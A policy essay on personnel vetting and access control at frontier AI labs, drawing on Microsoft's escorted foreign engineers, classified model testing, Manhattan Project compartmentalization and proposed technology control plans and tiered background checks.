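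An engineer in China would take on a repair request and meet an escort on a video call. The engineer briefly described the job and sent the commands, and the escort pasted them into the government's system. Because the engineer did not type into the system, Microsoft could say he had no direct access to it.

Many escorts did not understand what they were pasting. One contractor's job advertisement required a Secret clearance but listed technical skills only as desirable, with pay starting at $18 an hour. The contractor's team of about 50 escorts handled hundreds of interactions a month with Microsoft staff in China. "We're trusting that what they're doing isn't malicious, but we really can't tell," one escort told ProPublica. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, said an escort would have no idea if a file called "fix_servers.sh" did something harmful.

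Microsoft replied that it trained the escorts and also reviewed requests internally. A former vice president said audit logs and other safeguards left minimal risk. There is no public evidence that an escorted engineer ever attacked the government. But a log is useful only if someone who understands the commands reads it in time. Erickson himself said the benefit of an escort was a recording and a witness.

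Federal guidance on maintenance in government offices already called for escorts who were cleared and technically qualified, but Microsoft's escorts often had only the clearance. Microsoft said it had told the government about the arrangement, but ProPublica obtained a security plan the company had submitted to the Defense Department and found no mention of foreign engineers or of operations in China.

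Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for the Defense Department's systems within days of the first report. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, wrote on X that foreign engineers "from any country" should never maintain or access the systems, ProPublica reported. The rules his department issued that September were less strict, allowing staff from "non-adversarial countries" to work on its cloud systems under supervision, according to ProPublica. Escorts must now be technically qualified in the system concerned, and logs must identify the escort and the worker being supervised, their countries of origin, the commands they ran and the settings they changed. Microsoft declined to tell ProPublica whether it would continue to use escorts.

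The new standard would strain a frontier lab's staffing, because a qualified escort for a specialist in model failures would have to be a cleared machine-learning engineer, and the lab is short of them. Escorting could still save some work, since checking a repair usually takes less skill than devising one, especially if the specialist has first tested it on an unclassified copy of the model. On a Secret network, though, the uncleared specialist could not view the screen, even with an escort.

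### Testing and adapting a model with secret material

In the second arrangement, a cleared team works with classified material in a closed facility with its own computers. The team might test whether a finished model reveals how to build a weapon, or fine-tune the model (train it further) on a smaller set of data, such as intelligence reports.

The government seems to want more testing of this kind. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises developers to prepare for classified benchmarking under the June 2 executive order, and to give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before release. The NSA director decides which models the process covers, according to Defense One (2026). The order rules out mandatory licensing or approval of new models, so the tests are voluntary. Memorandum 11 separately calls for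 high-security computing facilities and a test range for national security uses of AI.

The main difficulty is getting useful results out of the facility. Suppose a cleared team asks a model 200 secret questions about nuclear weapons and it gives dangerous answers to 12. Officials might tell the lab the general subject and the 6 percent failure rate, but not release the questions. The lab's uncleared safety researchers would then have to guess what went wrong. They could make the model refuse the whole subject, which would also frustrate nuclear engineers and students, or try a narrower fix and wait for another test. If each round of repairs and testing took two weeks, there would be time for only two in 30 days.

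Fine-tuning creates a different problem because a model can memorize parts of its training data. The government would have to treat a model fine-tuned on Secret documents as Secret, so the new weights could not return to the lab's ordinary offices. Whenever the lab produced a better model, the cleared team would have to repeat the fine-tuning. If the lab produced a new model every three months and each round of fine-tuning took six weeks, the team would spend almost half its time repeating earlier work.

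Non-citizens can still do much of the preparation. A researcher from India could develop a fine-tuning method and test it on public documents, and the cleared team could then use her code on the classified ones. This works as long as the classified data behave like the public data. If they don't, someone on the cleared team needs enough skill to change the method without her help. A team chosen mainly for their clearances would have the same trouble as Microsoft's escorts.

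### When the training itself is secret

If the government classified the training of frontier models, the secrets would include much of what researchers learn in their daily work, such as the model's design, the data mixture, the training code and the results of failed experiments. Even the hypothetical lab's 600 citizens would need clearances before they could return to their own project, and some might not get them.

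Non-citizens could continue to improve general software, study older models and publish research. Their cleared colleagues could read the results but could not tell them much in return. Suppose an Indian researcher proposed a cheaper way to train models, and the cleared team discovered that it failed on a very large model. They might not be able to tell her, and she could spend months improving a method that her company had already abandoned.

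The lab could instead divide the secret project into smaller parts, so that one team prepared data, another spread the training across thousands of chips, and only a few people saw the whole design. This would limit what one person could betray but make the model harder to build. If a training run starts to go badly, the cause could be in the data, the code, the chips or the design, and someone has to be able to examine all of them. Dividing the work would not solve the citizenship problem either, because each part would still be classified.

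### Foreign-born scientists in the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, did not exclude non-citizens. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, instead relied heavily on compartments, in which people were supposed to know only what they needed for their own jobs. This was practical for much of the workforce, but not for the scientists who designed the reactors and bombs. Many operators at the uranium plants in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, adjusted dials for months without knowing what their machines were for. Technicians who install chips in an AI data center could probably work in much the same way.

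Enrico Fermi, a physicist from Rome, reached New York in January 1939. In 1940, Army intelligence called him a Fascist and advised against giving him secret work, although he had left Italy because its new racial laws threatened his Jewish wife. He became an enemy alien when Italy and the United States went to war in December 1941. On December 2, 1942, his team in Chicago ran the first nuclear reactor. Today's clearance rule would have kept him out of the project until he became a citizen in July 1944, 19 months after the reactor first ran.

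The Army gave the same advice about Leo Szilard, the Hungarian physicist who had conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and worked with Fermi on the reactor. In 1942 Groves tried to have Szilard interned as an enemy alien, but Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, refused. Agents followed Szilard instead but did not find that he was a spy. He became a citizen in March 1943. After the war, Szilard told Congress that compartments had delayed the bomb by about 18 months because scientists could not combine what they knew. He had quarreled with Groves for years and his estimate cannot be checked, but Robert Oppenheimer had a similar worry. As director of Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs, Oppenheimer persuaded Groves to let its scientists discuss their work across teams, while guards and mail censors kept the laboratory as a whole closed off from the outside.

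Klaus Fuchs had access to classified work on the Manhattan Project. He was a German communist who fled to Britain in 1933 and became a British citizen in 1942, by which time he was already giving secrets to the Soviet Union. He came to New York in December 1943 with a group of British scientists, and Groves accepted Britain's assurance that he was reliable.

In New York, Fuchs worked on a method of enriching uranium. He later told British investigators that he knew little about reactors or plutonium at the time, so the compartments did limit what he could reveal. In August 1944, he moved to Los Alamos to work on the plutonium bomb. The following year he gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of it. The first Soviet bomb, which exploded in August 1949, closely followed the American design.

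Compartments could not keep secrets from Fuchs at Los Alamos, because he needed them to do his job. A citizens-only rule would have excluded him, but it would also have excluded Fermi when the project needed him most. It would still have admitted Theodore Hall and David Greenglass, both born in New York, who gave the Soviet Union secrets from the same laboratory.

A secret AI project would face the same problem with people who understand its methods. Stolen weights are a different danger, because a spy who copied them would have the finished product, while Soviet engineers who had Fuchs's description still had to produce plutonium and build a bomb. But an AI lab can let a researcher run experiments on a model without letting her download it, and its computers can record everything she does. These controls are useful even for an unclassified model.

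### Technology control plans

Even after a lab separates its classified work, most of its valuable technology remains in offices where non-citizens work. Defense contractors and chipmakers use technology control plans (TCPs) to decide which staff can access such technology. An article on vetting in Just Security lists the six elements that the Commerce Department looks for in a plan. The table lists what each could mean at a frontier lab.

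| Element | Example at a frontier lab |
|---|---|
| Management commitment | A senior executive is responsible for the plan and can refuse a team that wants faster access |
| Physical security | Teams that run weapons-related tests have separate rooms and entry badges |
| Information security | Accounts open only approved models and files, and few people can copy weights |
| Personnel screening | The lab checks immigration status and, for sensitive jobs, ties to foreign governments |
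| Training | Researchers learn which subjects are controlled and what to do if a model produces such information |
| Self-evaluation | Auditors check, for example, whether people who changed teams still have their old access |

Labs put these rules into practice through access tiers. A visa holder who studies how a model reasons might be able to query it and change a small copy, but not export the full weights or run weapons tests. Before he moves to a team that runs those tests, the lab reviews his access. If he needs an export license, the Commerce Department can make the plan's safeguards a condition of approval.

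Most companies record who opened which controlled file. Joe Khawam and Tim Schnabel point out in their July 2026 Just Security article that this is not enough for an AI lab, because a model can generate controlled information that was never in any file. They recommend logging employees' prompts to internal models and the models' responses. The logs could deter misuse, help the lab detect violations and give it the records it needs to report them to the government.

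Reading the logs would be a large job. Suppose 1,000 researchers each sent an internal model 200 questions a day, and software flagged one in every 1,000 answers for a person to check. Reviewers would have 200 answers to check each day, which would take nearly 17 hours at five minutes each. If the researchers also used AI agents to question the model, the number of flagged answers could be many times higher. The reviewers would themselves need permission to see controlled information, and a thief who broke into the logs would find much of the lab's most dangerous material in one place.

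### Vetting in proportion to access

Khawam and Schnabel argue that labs should investigate people according to the harm their access could do. Their proposal has roughly three levels.

| Access | Proposed vetting |
|---|---|
| Ordinary work | Immigration status and a check against government lists of restricted people |
| Questioning unreleased models, or running tests related to weapons or hacking | A deeper review of contacts with particular foreign countries |
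| Moving raw weights or disabling a model's safeguards | A detailed questionnaire, continuous vetting and factors from SEAD 4, such as foreign influence and money problems |

The US government grades jobs by the damage someone in them could do. A task force working on SL5, a very high security standard for AI, has proposed similar graduated checks.

Khawam and Schnabel expect that most employees would need only the first level. That is plausible for a whole company, including sales and finance staff, but less so for its researchers. Researchers at a frontier lab routinely query unreleased models, so the second level could cover most of the hypothetical lab's 1,000 researchers. The lab could reduce that number by giving people access only to the models they need. Otherwise, it might have to review hundreds of people's foreign contacts, and Chinese-born staff would face the most questions.

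The third level is easier to defend. If only 20 people can move the weights, a lab can investigate all of them carefully, including the American-born ones. It can also require two people to approve any transfer, which would help even if the investigation missed a spy.

Control plans and private vetting add protection inside the unclassified part of a lab, but they can't replace keeping classified work separate. A permanent resident who passed the third level would still be ineligible for a clearance. The lab also lacks the government's intelligence files, and it would have the same trouble government investigators have checking records from China or Russia.

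### Government help with vetting

Memorandum 11 could give labs some of that missing information. It gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the director of national intelligence and the NSA 120 days to develop security partnerships with AI companies. The partnerships "may include" help with personnel vetting, along with intelligence sharing on threats, joint exercises and better protection for data centers. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) stresses that companies do not have to join.

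The 120 days ended on October 3, 2026. By early December there was no public sign of a vetting program, its rules or the number of employees it had checked. The memorandum did not require agencies to publish their agreements, so they may have made some privately. The NSA was to work through its AI Security Center, since renamed. The mission statement on the NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center* page covers government national security systems and the defense industry but does not mention checking the staff of commercial labs.

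Government help with vetting could be unfair to researchers. If officials gave the lab only a recommendation about access, as Khawam and Schnabel suggest, a researcher might lose access to her best work without learning why. A vetting program for commercial labs could offer something like the statement of reasons and hearing that clearance applicants get, perhaps a review by an official who wasn't involved in the first recommendation.

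Later initiatives have not filled the gap. On September 29, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on what he now calls "super intelligence". The companies promised internal controls on their models, internal checks that those controls work, outside audits and oversight by a board committee (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). These measures mainly concern what the models do rather than who has access to them. If the government took responsibility for the labs' security, as Feldman and his coauthors proposed in November, leaving vetting to each company would presumably be harder.

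The labs have continued to add their own security measures. Anthropic says it has strict personnel vetting, access controls and monitoring for insider threats (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). It told investors that people had applied for jobs under false identities and that foreign states might pressure employees after they joined, which a check at hiring would miss. OpenAI has closed off parts of its offices with turnstiles and tented areas.

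Other Meta employees can't enter the Superintelligence Lab's building, and even senior vice presidents need approval to visit. Meta appears to restrict access by project rather than citizenship, since many of the lab's early members came from China.
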